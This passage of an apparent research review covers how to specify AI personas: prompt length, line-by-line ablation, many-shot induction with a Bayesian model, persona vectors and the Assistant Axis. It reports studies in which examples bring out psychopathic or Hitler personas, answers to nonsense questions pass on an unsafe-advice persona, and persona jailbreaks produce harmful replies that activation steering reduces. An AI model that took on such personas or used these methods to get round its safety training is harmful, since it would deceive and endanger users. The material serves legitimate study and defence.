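| 1,570 | 14.2 | 8.9 | 63.7% |
| 2,050 | 15.4 | 8.2 | 58.8% |

Neither measure rises or falls steadily with length, and the 15-token version predicted engagement as well as the 1,570-token one. In the larger model, going from the table to the 15-token version changed the distance far more than adding the next 2,000 tokens did. Bhattacharyya and colleagues added 1,200 to 1,500 tokens to each of ten personas and compared their moral choices with people's. Agreement with people fell from 0.82 to 0.78 for the best persona and rose from 0.46 to 0.50 for one of the worst, and the good personas stayed well ahead of the bad ones.

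Adding attributes had a much clearer effect and made the personas more alike, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues call persona manifold collapse. In Qwen 72B, personas with only an age and a gender were 14.4 apart on average. Adding education brought that down to 7.6, a decision-making style to 6.3, and a background to 5.9.

The measure can't show whether this is a loss of fidelity, because it compares personas with each other and not with a target. In the base version of Qwen 72B, the age-and-gender personas were only 9.1 apart and the fullest ones were 6.0 apart, almost the same as the 5.9 after post-training. The other two pairs of models follow the same pattern. This suggests that post-trained models may exaggerate a persona when given only its age and gender, and that further details may tone it down, in which case part of the collapse is an improvement.

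The comparison with people is more worrying. Bhattacharyya and colleagues checked whether the groups of people who disagree most are also the furthest apart as personas, and found correlations between −0.37 and 0.30. They tested only pairs of groups that disagree strongly. This narrows the range, which would weaken any correlation but shouldn't by itself make it negative. Combinations of attributes that included education or gender often performed well, while political identity and income together often performed poorly.

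In their tests, personas with only an age and a gender predicted engagement with tweets in three industries correctly 61.8% of the time, compared with 52.7% for detailed profiles of ideal customers and about 50% for a model with no persona. But people of assorted ages and genders probably resemble a brand's real audience more than a panel of ideal customers does, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of detail.

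*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) comes to the opposite conclusion about detail, reporting that more detailed and realistic profiles brought the distribution of personality scores closer to human norms. This is weaker evidence about single characters than it looks, because a population can have the right distribution even if every individual in it is wrong. The results are also compatible if detail helps only when the model could not have guessed it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues' prompt for a woman aged 18 to 24 describes her as curious and open-minded and mentions friendships and social media, which a model would probably have assumed. *Scaling Law*, by contrast, came close to human scores using detailed data about real people.

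So a page is worth writing when there are facts about the character that the model would otherwise get wrong.

### Several thousand tokens

Gulaya's 7,000-token behavioural specifications describe real people, based on their autobiographies. Each specification contains 8 to 12 basic principles, an account of how the person reasons and where their values conflict, and a set of if-then predictions. Gulaya also tested a plain list of facts that a model had extracted from the same half of each autobiography. The table shows the average gain over no context, on the five-point scale, for the nine little-known authors.

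| Context | Tokens | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 7,000 | 0.68 |
| List of facts | 10,000 | 0.80 |
| Both | 17,000 | 0.89 |
| Half the autobiography | 163,000 | 0.91 |

The two shorter texts together did nearly as well as the book, which was almost ten times as long, so most of the book was unnecessary. The list of facts did slightly better than the carefully structured specification, but it was somewhat longer.

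Gulaya argues that the form of a description matters more than its size, and compares the inputs that several benchmarks give a model: one-line descriptors of 20 to 50 tokens, survey summaries of 3,750 tokens, and full survey transcripts of about 32,000 tokens. But the benchmarks set different tasks, and nobody ran the same people through all of them, so the comparison can't separate the effect of form from that of size.

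A small follow-up with three of the authors is more informative. Letta, a commercial memory system, has a model write and rewrite its own notes as it reads. These notes scored higher than the specification for all three authors: 3.10 against 2.83 for Philip Hamerton, 2.76 against 1.56 for Georg Ebers, and 2.42 against 2.04 for Bābur. Hamerton's notes were about a third shorter than his specification, but Bābur's were nine times as long as his, and more than half of their sentences had a near-duplicate.

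The notes keep the names of people and places, which the specifications leave out by design. One question about Ebers depended on King Frederick William IV, and the model scored 4.0 with the notes, which name him, and 1.8 with the specification. On some questions that depended on a principle, the notes led to confident wrong answers and the specification did better. So form matters, but the more abstract form isn't always better. *From Memory to Behavior* (2026) also found an advantage for form over size, as its structured descriptions of six social media influencers led to better role-play than a rival method that used more tokens.

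A long specification can also do harm. For Augustine, Olaudah Equiano and Zitkala-Ša, whom the model could predict better to begin with, Gulaya's specifications added almost nothing or lowered the score. A specification this long makes sense mainly for someone the model doesn't know, when the aim is to match that person's particular judgements.

### How much the wording matters

To tell whether a 150-token description works better than a 15-token one, we need to know how much a score changes when only the wording does. In Bhattacharyya and colleagues' test of three paraphrases, the average distance between personas in Qwen 72B barely changed (16.3, 16.3 and 16.8), but an average can hide changes in individual personas.

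Won and Hu tried two other versions of their line, one adding that the speaker "grew up using" the language and the other that the speaker "currently" used it. On 100 questions with two models, the effects changed in size but mostly kept their direction. The direction was the same in all versions for 14 of 17 measures of style, all eight measures of practical guidance, and the shift in choices between confronting and redirecting. The three style measures that flipped had not been significant.

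*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) compared three wordings of a demographic persona prompt that all gave the same information, and scores differed by up to 13.3 percentage points. Switching between four designs for the simulated participants changed the scores more in every comparison, but 13 points is still larger than many of the differences people report between prompts.

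Rewording a description can change whether it passes a fixed threshold without changing whether it scores higher than another description. It makes sense to test each candidate in at least three wordings and to ignore any advantage smaller than the spread in scores among those wordings.

### Removing one line at a time

Cutting a long description down is mostly a matter of patience. xAI, for example, searched its system prompt for the lines that had changed the character of its chatbot, Grok. For a character that we want to keep, the procedure is:

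1. Run the full description several times on the same situations, to see how much the score varies by chance.
2. Remove one line, score the character again and put the line back. Repeat this for every line.
3. Keep each line whose removal lowers fidelity by more than the chance variation. Remove all the others together and score the character again.
4. If the score has fallen, put the removed lines back one at a time until it recovers.
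5. Test the result on new situations and in other wordings.

With 40 lines, 100 situations and three runs of each, the second step alone requires 12,000 replies. Lines often duplicate one another's effects, so a line that seemed to make no difference in this step may still matter once other lines are deleted.

In *PersonaForge*, Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of this in prompts that make a model imitate a user of an AI assistant. They wrote prompts for 40 personas and compared six measures of behaviour, such as message length and how often the user changed the subject. Removing any one of the personality traits, the human flaws or the instructions on behaviour changed at most one measure significantly, but removing all three changed five. Someone who tested these parts only separately could easily have thrown out all three. Removing only the persona's background memories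 changed four measures, because a user with nothing left to reveal puts everything into the first message.

Gulaya ran into both redundancy and noise. In 16 cases where a specification had greatly improved an answer, Gulaya replaced the sentence that seemed most responsible with neutral filler. The score fell by an average of 0.05 points (95% confidence interval −0.35 to 0.45). Replacing the sentence with its opposite raised the score by 0.24 points, which is hard to explain if that sentence had caused the improvement. But rerunning the original specifications gave scores 1.44 points lower on average than the first time. Some of that drop is to be expected because Gulaya had picked cases with unusually high scores. With that much variation, 16 cases are too few to show whether a single sentence matters.

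Shortening a prompt might also change behaviour regardless of what the removed text said. *PsyAgent* (2026) controlled for this by replacing a profile's content with mismatched material while keeping the prompt at about 514 tokens. Length alone did not explain the loss in performance. However, the mismatched material may itself have lowered performance, so neutral filler is probably a better replacement.

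Lines that suppress the model's defaults are good candidates to keep. *Back in Style* (2026) tested GPT-5 mini with persona descriptions that left out the list of what each persona must and must not do. The rank correlation measuring how closely the personas kept to their specified style fell from 0.62 to 0.49, and they sounded more like the helpful Assistant. The shortened descriptions still did much better than a simpler description, which scored 0.18.

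The procedure finds a short version of the description we started with. A description with different content could be even shorter, so it is worth repeating the search from a second starting point.

### Failures that can look like success

When a description is far too short, the failure is usually obvious. *Point of Order* (2025), which simulated civic debates, found that models without persona information often gave generic replies or summarised the discussion instead of speaking in character. Other failures are easier to miss because the model still seems to be in character.

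In a caricature, the traits appear more strongly or more often than they should. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) put personas into simulated social networks and removed the political parts of their descriptions piece by piece. The networks polarised mainly because of the personas' internal instructions, not just their demographic labels. We can detect a caricature by testing the character in situations where the target and the default Assistant should act alike. If the character turns a question about train times into a political argument, some line in its description is too strong, and removing lines one at a time should show which one.

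A description can also bring in a stereotype that nobody asked for. *The Personality Trap* (2026) had models invent people from their answers to personality tests. When the researchers set psychoticism to its maximum, several models produced a markedly inflated share of LGBTQ+ and non-binary people. To detect this kind of effect, we can generate many versions of the character with and without a given line of the description, then compare attributes that the description doesn't specify, such as age, gender and occupation.

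A description can change a character's voice without changing its choices, and this failure is the hardest to notice. Won and Hu's native speakers came close to it. A judge who reads open-ended replies sees the new style in every one and may score it highly. A better check is to have the character choose between fixed options, with and without the description, and see whether its choices move towards the target's. If only the style has improved, more adjectives probably won't help, and the description should include what the character does in particular situations.

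## Using examples in place of a description

A line about what a character does in a particular situation is close to an example. Instead of describing the character, a developer can fill the context with exchanges in which the character has already replied. Researchers call each exchange a shot. The model has to infer who would have given those replies and answer the next question as that person would.

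Andreas's small network did much the same when it inferred an author's type from the first few words of an article. In a chat, the Assistant's earlier replies give the model this kind of evidence about the Assistant. It hardly matters who wrote those replies, because the model receives them as text, like the rest of the context. Someone who can't describe a character but has a record of what it said can paste in the record.

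### Five personas and up to 128 shots

Work on long contexts in 2024 found that dozens or hundreds of examples can bring out behaviour that a few can't, and that the effect grows as a power of the number of examples. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) builds on this with an equation that predicts how many examples a persona needs.

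The experiment used five sets of 1,000 statements, one for each persona. One persona is psychopathic, one is Machiavellian and one is narcissistic. A fourth believes that nothing is morally right or wrong, and a fifth believes that life has no meaning. Post-training discourages all five, so a model is unlikely at first to answer as any of them. Each question asks whether the model would say a given statement. Each persona accepts half of its statements and rejects the other half, so a model that always says yes matches the persona only half the time.

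Bigelow and colleagues put between 0 and 128 questions into the context, all with the persona's answers, and measured the probability that the model would give the persona's answer to a new one. They did this for 25 context lengths and averaged over 100 random selections of examples at each length. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The team also repeated the tests with different strengths of activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's internal activity while it runs. (They found the direction by comparing average activity on two contrasting sets of examples.)

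The probability typically changed slowly at first, then climbed quickly and levelled off near its maximum. Steering towards the persona made the climb occur with fewer examples, and steering away from it made the climb occur with more.

### How the evidence adds up

Bigelow and colleagues explain this curve with Bayes' rule. Let $c$ be the persona, $c'$ every other way of answering, and $x$ a context with $N$ examples. The odds of the persona after the examples are its odds beforehand, multiplied by how much better it explains them than the alternative does:

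$$\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} \times \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The log prior odds don't depend on the examples, so we can write them as a constant $b$, which is negative when the model assigns the persona a low prior probability.

The other term is the evidence. Every example has the persona's answer, so the persona explains all of them, while the alternative gets each one wrong. If every miss counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to $N$. But models seem to learn less from later examples than from earlier ones. Bigelow and colleagues follow earlier work in assuming that the $n$th example contributes $A/n^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Adding up the contributions gives approximately

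$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{A}{n^{\alpha}} \approx \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\,N^{1-\alpha} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The derivation assumes this discount without explaining it. The discount may arise partly because later examples repeat earlier ones, as a twentieth callous answer reveals little about someone that the first nineteen did not.

For steering, they assume that a model represents its belief in the persona along a straight line in its internal activity. Moving a fixed distance along that line then changes the log odds by a fixed amount, whatever the context contains. If $m$ is the strength of the steering and $a$ is the model's sensitivity to it, the shift is $am$. The log odds $L$ and the probability $p$ of the persona's answer are then

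$$L = b + am + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-L}}$$

The persona reaches even odds when $L = 0$, which happens at

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{am + b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

In this account, examples supply evidence and steering changes the prior. Training may change the prior too.

### Why the change looks sudden

Suppose, for illustration, that a persona has a prior probability of 1% and that $N$ examples add $0.6N^{0.6}$ to its log odds. The prior log odds are $\ln(0.01/0.99) \approx -4.6$, so reaching even odds requires $0.6N^{0.6} = 4.6$, which gives $N \approx 30$. If steering adds 2.3 to the log odds, the examples have to add only the other 2.3, and about 9 are enough. Steering supplies half of the required increase but saves more than half of the examples, because each additional example adds less evidence than the one before.

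| Examples | Log odds | Probability | Probability with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.6 | 1% | 9% |
| 5 | −3.0 | 5% | 33% |
| 10 | −2.2 | 10% | 52% |
| 20 | −1.0 | 27% | 79% |
| 30 | 0.0 | 51% | 91% |
| 50 | 1.7 | 84% | 98% |
| 100 | 4.9 | 99% | over 99% |

The log odds $L$ rise gradually with more examples. Without steering, the first ten examples add 2.4 to $L$ and the next twenty add 2.2. The probability $p$ rises by 9 points over the first ten and by 41 over the next twenty, because a small change in $L$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. That factor is about 0.01 when $p$ is 1% and 0.25 when $p$ is 50%, so the same piece of evidence changes the probability about 25 times as much at 50% as at 1%.

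The change is only relatively sudden, though. Here, going from 10% to 90% takes 47 more examples, and the climb looks steeper on a graph with a logarithmic axis. The danger is that someone who tests a model with five or ten examples will see little sign of a persona that is dominant by fifty.

A less likely persona doesn't need proportionally more examples. If the prior is ten times lower, at 0.1%, the same calculation gives about 59 examples, which is only twice as many.

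Raising the persona's probability from 1% to 50% means multiplying its odds by 99, which takes 6.6 bits of evidence. If everyone except the persona answered at random, each matching answer would double the odds, and seven examples would be enough. The model in the example needs thirty because even the first answer less than doubles the odds. At a rough guess of 30 to 40 tokens per exchange, thirty examples take up about 1,000 tokens. "You are a psychopath" takes fewer than ten, although a post-trained model may not adopt the persona.

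### How well the equation predicts real models

Averaged over the five personas, the correlation between predicted and observed probabilities on held-out data was 0.98 for Llama, 0.98 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. The correlations for $N^*$, the number of examples at which the persona takes over, were 0.97 for Llama, 0.91 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma.

This is impressive for an equation with four adjustable numbers, but the test was fairly easy. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the numbers separately for each persona and model, and held out only a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time, so each fit already included data from the same persona at every context length. Many of the observations also lie on the plateau near 100%, which is not hard to predict once a curve has reached it. The result shows that the equation interpolates well between steering strengths, but not that we could measure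 a new persona at five examples and predict what happens at fifty, which would be much more useful for a developer.

The observations are also averages over 100 contexts. The equation fits individual contexts less well, so when it predicts a switch at thirty examples, a particular set of thirty may not work. The pattern breaks down under very strong steering, which makes the model's answers drift towards chance even when the context is full of examples.

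The equation also holds beyond the original five personas. With traits that suit a model better, such as an interest in science, the correlation was 0.87. In Llama 3.1 70B it was 0.98, and that larger model began to match the personas after only a few examples. If this trend continues, models will need fewer examples as they get better at using them.

### Facts that add up to a person

Examples can also identify someone without containing any opinions. In *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (2026), Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B a context of biographical questions and answers about Adolf Hitler, each harmless by itself, on matters like his birthplace and taste in music. The share of replies in which the model identified itself as Hitler followed the same S-shaped curve, with the switch at about six facts. Its answers to unrelated questions also became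 less acceptable. Their average score over 38 questions fell from about 91 to about 74, where 100 is fully acceptable.

A fuller study by Kim, Berczi and Ududec covered nine personas and thirteen models. Models adopted the persona's identity more than half the time after 3 to 10 facts. When the persona was a harmless figure, they fully adopted it and gave almost no objectionable answers, so the facts seem to bring in a particular person's views rather than a general tendency to misbehave.

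But this works only if the facts lead to somebody the model already knows. Training on archaic bird names can change a model, but putting up to 90 examples of them in the context had essentially no effect when Berczi and colleagues tried it. Lists of German cities and Israeli dishes did nothing either. A set of biographical facts therefore works more like a long name than a description.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) compared descriptions with examples for ten historical figures, such as Charles Darwin and Thucydides, and five generic types, such as an Athenian chronicler. They gave Llama 3.3 70B either a system prompt with the character's name, period, manner and limits of knowledge (about a hundred words for Darwin) or biographical questions and answers that didn't name the character. A judge model then determined how often replies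 to questions about identity fitted the character, and scored answers to open questions from 0 to 100 for how in-character they were.

| Specification | Identity | Answers to open questions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 facts | 0.3% | 3.2 |
| 10 facts | 25.1% | 13.1 |
| 20 facts | 46.9% | 28.4 |
| 32 facts | 50.4% | 30.4 |
| System prompt | 100% | 59.0 |

The average of about 50% after 32 facts looks much worse than Kim and colleagues' result, but scores varied widely between characters. Some of the famous ones reached 80% to 100%, while some obscure ones stayed at zero. Adding more facts of the same kind may never help with the obscure characters, because the facts don't point to anyone the model can recognise.

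### When examples beat a description

A description works much better than examples when the character has a name the model knows, but examples work better when the character is a private person and the aim is to reproduce that person's answers.

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia et al., 2025) collected answers to about 500 questions from each of more than 2,000 people and had models predict some of the answers from the rest. GPT-4.1 mini was 71.7% accurate when given a person's past answers in full and 68.0% accurate when given a written summary of the person instead. Adding the summary to a structured list of the answers lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 67.9%. People who took the same questions twice were about 82% consistent, so predictions from the full answers came reasonably close to the ceiling.

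Summarising someone's answers means choosing in advance what matters about them, and may leave out the answer that would have settled the next question. Gulaya's specifications had the same problem when they left out the names of people and places. But the advantage here is under four points, in one model, and an earlier study found that summarising interview transcripts barely reduced accuracy, according to *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026). Interviews may lose less when summarised because people explain themselves in them, whereas a survey answer is often just a number.

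High accuracy can also come from general knowledge about people. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that models often predicted personality scores with a low average error while staying close to what they would have predicted for anyone. Toubia and colleagues compared their accuracy with random guessing, which is too weak a baseline to rule this out. Another person's answers would be a better baseline, similar to Gulaya's randomly assigned specifications.

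The choice of examples matters as well as their number. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) gives a simple argument for why. If only one of five possible personas would agree with a certain statement, a yes identifies the persona and gives $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits of information. A no rules out only one of the five and gives $\log_2(5/4) \approx 0.3$ bits, about a seventh as much.

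For narcissism, *PICLe* (2024), an older method for choosing persona examples, selected claims to be superior, with the answer yes. Selecting by the probability a model assigned to each statement instead produced lines such as "It's not all about me", with the answer no. A narcissist would reject that line, but so might someone who was in a bad mood or misread the question.

Full statements in the character's own voice may be better still. Yan and colleagues averaged the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B over each persona's examples to get one reference point per persona. They then described the activity in any new context as a weighted mix of these points, with the weights adding up to 1. When the context contained statements by one of three personas, the weight on that persona rose from 0.33 to an average of 0.96 after 128 statements. With yes-or-no questions and five personas, it rose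 from 0.20 to around 0.70.

These two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the number of personas and the part of the network differed. But a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how the character talks, so we expect it to convey less about the character than a complete reply. For a character whose manner matters, it makes sense to use complete replies, pick situations where the default Assistant would have replied differently, and vary them enough that each example adds something.

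### Answers to nonsense questions

An example can apparently carry some information about a persona even when its content is unrelated to the persona. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* (Radmard, 2025) tested this with questions like whether teaspoons would whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami.

In the first stage of the experiment, one prompt told the model to give unsafe advice in a single area, such as medicine, finance or sport, and another told it to give good advice. After the model had answered some questions in that area, Radmard asked it the nonsense questions and recorded how strongly it leaned towards yes or no. He kept the questions on which the two personas differed most. In the second stage, he put those questions, with the answers that one of the personas had favoured, into a new context that contained no persona prompt and no advice. Each answer was yes or no, so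 it carried at most one bit.

He then measured whether the new context made unsafe answers more likely than the same questions with random answers did. In Mistral Small 24B, answers from the "unsafe" persona shifted the model towards unsafe advice in every area he tested, even those the original prompt hadn't mentioned. Llama 3.1 8B's results were much less consistent. Its financial advice hardly changed, and only answers from the medical persona had a robust effect on every area.

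In one control, Radmard removed the persona prompt before asking the nonsense questions but left the unsafe advice in the conversation. For Mistral, this reversed the effect of the answers. He suggests that the model became defensive because nothing explained the bad advice, and that its answers passed on this defensiveness. This is possible, but he proposed the explanation after seeing the result.

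We shouldn't rely much on this experiment. The moderators of LessWrong, an internet forum with many posts about AI, rejected Radmard's post as below their standard for writing on the subject. However, the post has a paper behind it, *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* (2025). Feng and Radmard (2025) linked to the paper in a second post on the forum ten days later, and the website of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, lists it with an abstract. The method is a bigger concern. Radmard selected the questions that separated the personas best, and measured shifts in the probability of prepared answers instead of what the models wrote. Both choices make a weak effect easier to detect, and he says that they amplify it.

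If the effect is real, it makes the shortest specification harder to identify. Such answers would encode the character in a way that depends on quirks of the model that produced them, so a reader wouldn't find it in the text, and the answers might have no effect on another model.

### A character or only a pattern of answers?

When a model gives the psychopath's answers to a hundred questions, it may have taken on a psychopathic character, or it may have learned a rule for answering this kind of question, such as saying the opposite of what the Assistant would normally say. For a persona that post-training has suppressed, the rule and the persona give nearly the same answers. Bigelow and colleagues always tested with more statements from the same set.

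The paper's own control shows that the equation can't settle this. The control gave Llama sentences from financial news with the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentiment swapped around, and tested whether it would learn the new labels. The same equation fitted the results with a correlation of 0.96, even though swapped labels aren't a character and the model needed many more examples to learn them than it did for a persona. A good fit therefore suggests that a model is accumulating evidence about something, but doesn't show what that is.

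Answers that carry over to different questions are better evidence for a character. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, gave models the answers of 272 Taiwanese students to one psychological questionnaire and had the models answer six others as each student. The questionnaires covered different subjects, including empathy, loneliness and satisfaction with life. The larger models largely reproduced the pattern of correlations among the students' traits, and a check ruled out simple copying from the prompt as the explanation. The pattern remained in a smaller test that left out the questionnaires' names.

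So the models inferred something about the person behind the answers, but they made the links between traits too strong. In models with at least 7 billion parameters, the links were about 1.2 to 1.4 times as strong as in the students, even after a correction for the unreliability of the questionnaires. A model that fills in a person from a few answers apparently makes that person more consistent than real people are, which is another way to produce a caricature.

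Another weakness of the questionnaires is that, like the yes-or-no statements, they measure self-reports, which Han and colleagues found to be a poor guide to behaviour. The biographical experiments are somewhat better in this respect, since a few facts about someone's life changed the answers to open questions about other topics.

What happens inside the model is hard to classify as either a character or a rule. Yan and colleagues mixed 32 statements, some by a psychopath and the rest by someone interested in science, and the weight on the psychopath rose almost in a straight line with the psychopath's share of the statements. If the model were deciding which of the two people wrote everything, it should be nearly certain when 24 statements come from one and 8 from the other. A straight line looks more like an average of the statements in the context. The model may take that average in its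 early layers and commit to a persona later, or it may play a blend of the two. Either way, a developer who mixes examples from two sources can't count on getting one of the two characters.

The model may also detect that it is playing a part. A reader of Berczi and colleagues' post tried a similar set-up, and Llama's replies included remarks that someone seemed to be assembling a profile of a person. The researchers answered that they had seen this too, and that bringing out a persona with examples is largely role-play.

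Sturgeon and colleagues looked for a deeper change by training a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. They applied it to falsehoods that people in the character's time believed, such as that a luminiferous aether carries light waves. After the model read 32 facts about a character, these falsehoods kept more of their truth score than other falsehoods on the same topics, by 0.88 on the classifier's scale. The difference was 0.67 after facts about other characters' lives and 0.33 after ordinary encyclopedia facts. Much of the effect in Llama therefore came from reading about historical people in general, rather than about the particular character. The classifier also still scored the period's false beliefs well below true statements, even when the model was speaking as someone who held them, such as Darwin.

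That may not matter to someone who wants a convincing Darwin, since an actor can play him without believing in the aether. It matters if the character is supposed to guide choices in situations that the examples didn't cover, because a model that has learned only to sound like someone may choose as the Assistant would. To find out, a researcher can give the examples in one form and test in another, for instance by putting yes-or-no answers into the context and then having the model carry out a task in which the character and the Assistant would act differently. The researcher can also ask questions on which the two agree, because a model that has merely learned to reverse its usual answers would get those wrong.

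## Setting the character by changing activations

Descriptions and examples change a model's character by changing its activations, the internal values it computes as it runs. A researcher who can run the model on their own computers can also change these values directly, without adding text to the context.

A model represents each token it reads as a long list of numbers called activations, which, unlike the model's weights, depend on the text. Each layer computes an update from these lists and adds it to them. After the last layer, the model turns the final list into probabilities for the next token. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 of these activations for each token and updates them in 32 layers.

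We can treat a list of 4,096 numbers as a point in 4,096-dimensional space. Activation steering adds a second list of the same length, which moves the point in a particular direction. This is the steering term in Bigelow and colleagues' equation. To steer toward a trait, we need to know which direction corresponds to it.

### Finding the direction for a trait

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, automated the search so that it needs only a trait's name and a short description. For rudeness, it would go like this:

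1. Another language model writes five instructions to be rude, five to be polite, and 40 questions that ask for neither. Half of the questions are for finding the direction and half are for testing it.
2. The model under study answers the first 20 questions under each instruction. A judge model throws out incoherent answers and answers that don't follow the instruction.
3. For each remaining answer, the researcher records the activations at one layer and averages them over the answer's tokens.
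4. The researcher averages the results over all the rude answers and over all the polite ones, and subtracts the second average from the first.

The result is the persona vector for rudeness:

$$v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}$$

Suppose activations had only three numbers, and the averages were (2, 5, 1) for rude answers and (2, 1, 3) for polite ones. Then $v$ is (0, 4, −2). The first number cancels because it is the same in both sets. It might represent the topic, since both sets answer the same questions. To steer the model, we add a multiple of $v$ to the activations at every token:

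$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, this adds (0, 2, −1). A larger $\alpha$ should make the model ruder, and a negative one should make it more polite.

The subtraction also keeps anything else that consistently differs between the two sets. If the rude answers are shorter, $v$ will partly be a direction for brevity.

A persona vector can measure a trait as well as change it. The inner product $\langle h, v \rangle$ gives the position of the activations along the trait's direction, and Chen and colleagues used this to detect when further training had shifted a model's character. Measuring a trait seems to be easier than changing it. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites one study in which directions for the Big Five traits were good at detecting a trait but weaker at producing it, and another in which the five directions were not independent.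 A push towards extraversion may therefore change other traits.

### A map of 275 roles

A character is more than one trait, so Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied a similar method to whole roles in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With Claude's help, they came up with 275 roles, including gamer, editor, oracle and ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role. They also collected 1,200 responses from each model as its ordinary self.

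A judge model sorted the responses into full role-play, partial role-play, in which the model still identified as an AI, and no role-play. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations at a middle layer separately for full and partial role-play, so one role could produce two vectors. They dropped any set with fewer than ten responses.

They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on.

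| Model | Role vectors | Components that explain 70% of the variation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 |

The first component has ghosts, bards and hermits at one end and reviewers, evaluators and consultants at the other. The roles fall in largely the same places along it in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 between any two models. The second component differs more between models. In Qwen and Llama it runs from swarms and hives to teenagers and procrastinators, while in Gemma it runs from chefs and bartenders to theorists. The third component has little in common across the three models.

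Lu and colleagues then located the default Assistant on this map. On a scale from 0 to 1 that covers all the roles, it was 0.03 from one end of the first component and at least 0.27 from either end of each of the other nine components in the top ten. So the main way the roles differ is roughly in how much they resemble the Assistant.

To measure this directly, they subtracted the average of all the full role-play vectors from the average for the default Assistant, and called the result the Assistant Axis. Its cosine similarity with the first component, measured in the middle layer, was above 0.71 in all three models, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. They recommend the subtraction for other models too, because the first component may not have the same meaning in every model. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, it did not clearly separate Assistant-like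 roles from the rest.

### What the small number of components means

The analysis doesn't show that 4 to 19 numbers are enough to specify a character.

The components separate 275 stock roles, and picking one of them takes only about 8 bits. Each vector is also an average over as many as 1,200 responses, which removes most of what a character does differently from one question to the next. The components leave 30% of the differences between roles unexplained. They may make it easy to identify a detective, while everything that separates Sherlock Holmes from other detectives may lie in that 30%.

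Lu and colleagues also found that, across 18,777 ordinary Assistant responses from a collection of chats, the components of persona space explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance in activations, depending on the model. They think the rest mostly reflects the content and syntax of the responses. That is plausible, but a character's choices also appear in the content, and we can't tell from these components how much of the remaining 66% to 81% depends on which character is speaking.

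A single point in activation space is also a poor description of a character, because activations change while the character stays recognisably the same, much as a person's mood can change without making them a different person. For this reason, *Where is the Mind?* (2026) argues that a persona corresponds to a region of the space.

The low dimension makes monitoring practical. One number per reply shows roughly how far the model is from its default, though not which character it has adopted.

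### Pushing a model along the axis

To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues picked 50 roles that are close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. Models usually still present themselves as an AI when playing these roles. Qwen, told to be an economist and asked where it came from, answered that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. As a debugger, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. With stronger steering, the debugger was called C-17 and prayed to "the god of the code".

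When steered away from the Assistant, Qwen usually became a human, Gemma preferred nonhuman identities, and Llama took on human and nonhuman identities about equally often. At extreme strengths, Llama and Gemma turned to mystical, theatrical prose whatever the role. So steering away from the Assistant doesn't determine who the model becomes. At moderate strengths, the prompt still determines that, and steering makes the model take a short prompt more literally.

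Steering towards the Assistant has the opposite effect. Lu and colleagues tested this on 1,100 jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful persona. Without steering, these produced harmful replies between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question without a persona. Steering reduced the rate significantly, mostly without outright refusals. For example, when Llama was told to be a violent eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt businesses, with steering it recommended boycotts and complaints to the regulator.

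### Conversations that move a model without steering

Ordinary conversation can also move a model along the axis. Lu and colleagues had three other models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) play users who wanted coding help, writing help, emotional support, or a philosophical discussion about AI. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each subject. The models under test had no system prompt, and nobody tried to jailbreak them.

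The models stayed close to the Assistant in coding conversations and mostly stayed close in writing conversations, although Gemma drifted somewhat when users wanted a particular voice. All three models moved well away from the Assistant in therapy and philosophy conversations, whichever model played the user.

The data suggest that a model's position on the axis depends mainly on what the user has just written, although the word "drift" implies that the character wears out as a conversation gets longer. Lu and colleagues found that the meaning of the user's latest message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Messages that demanded an account of the model's inner experience, or disclosed emotional distress, led to positions far from the Assistant, and requests for checklists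 or technical explanations led to positions near it.

The effect can therefore reverse. In one conversation, a jailbreak told Qwen to act as a broker of inside information, and Qwen gave unethical advice. After the user asked several ordinary questions about doing research as a hobby trader, Qwen's activations returned to the Assistant's range. In half of the runs, it then refused to help with a fake passport.

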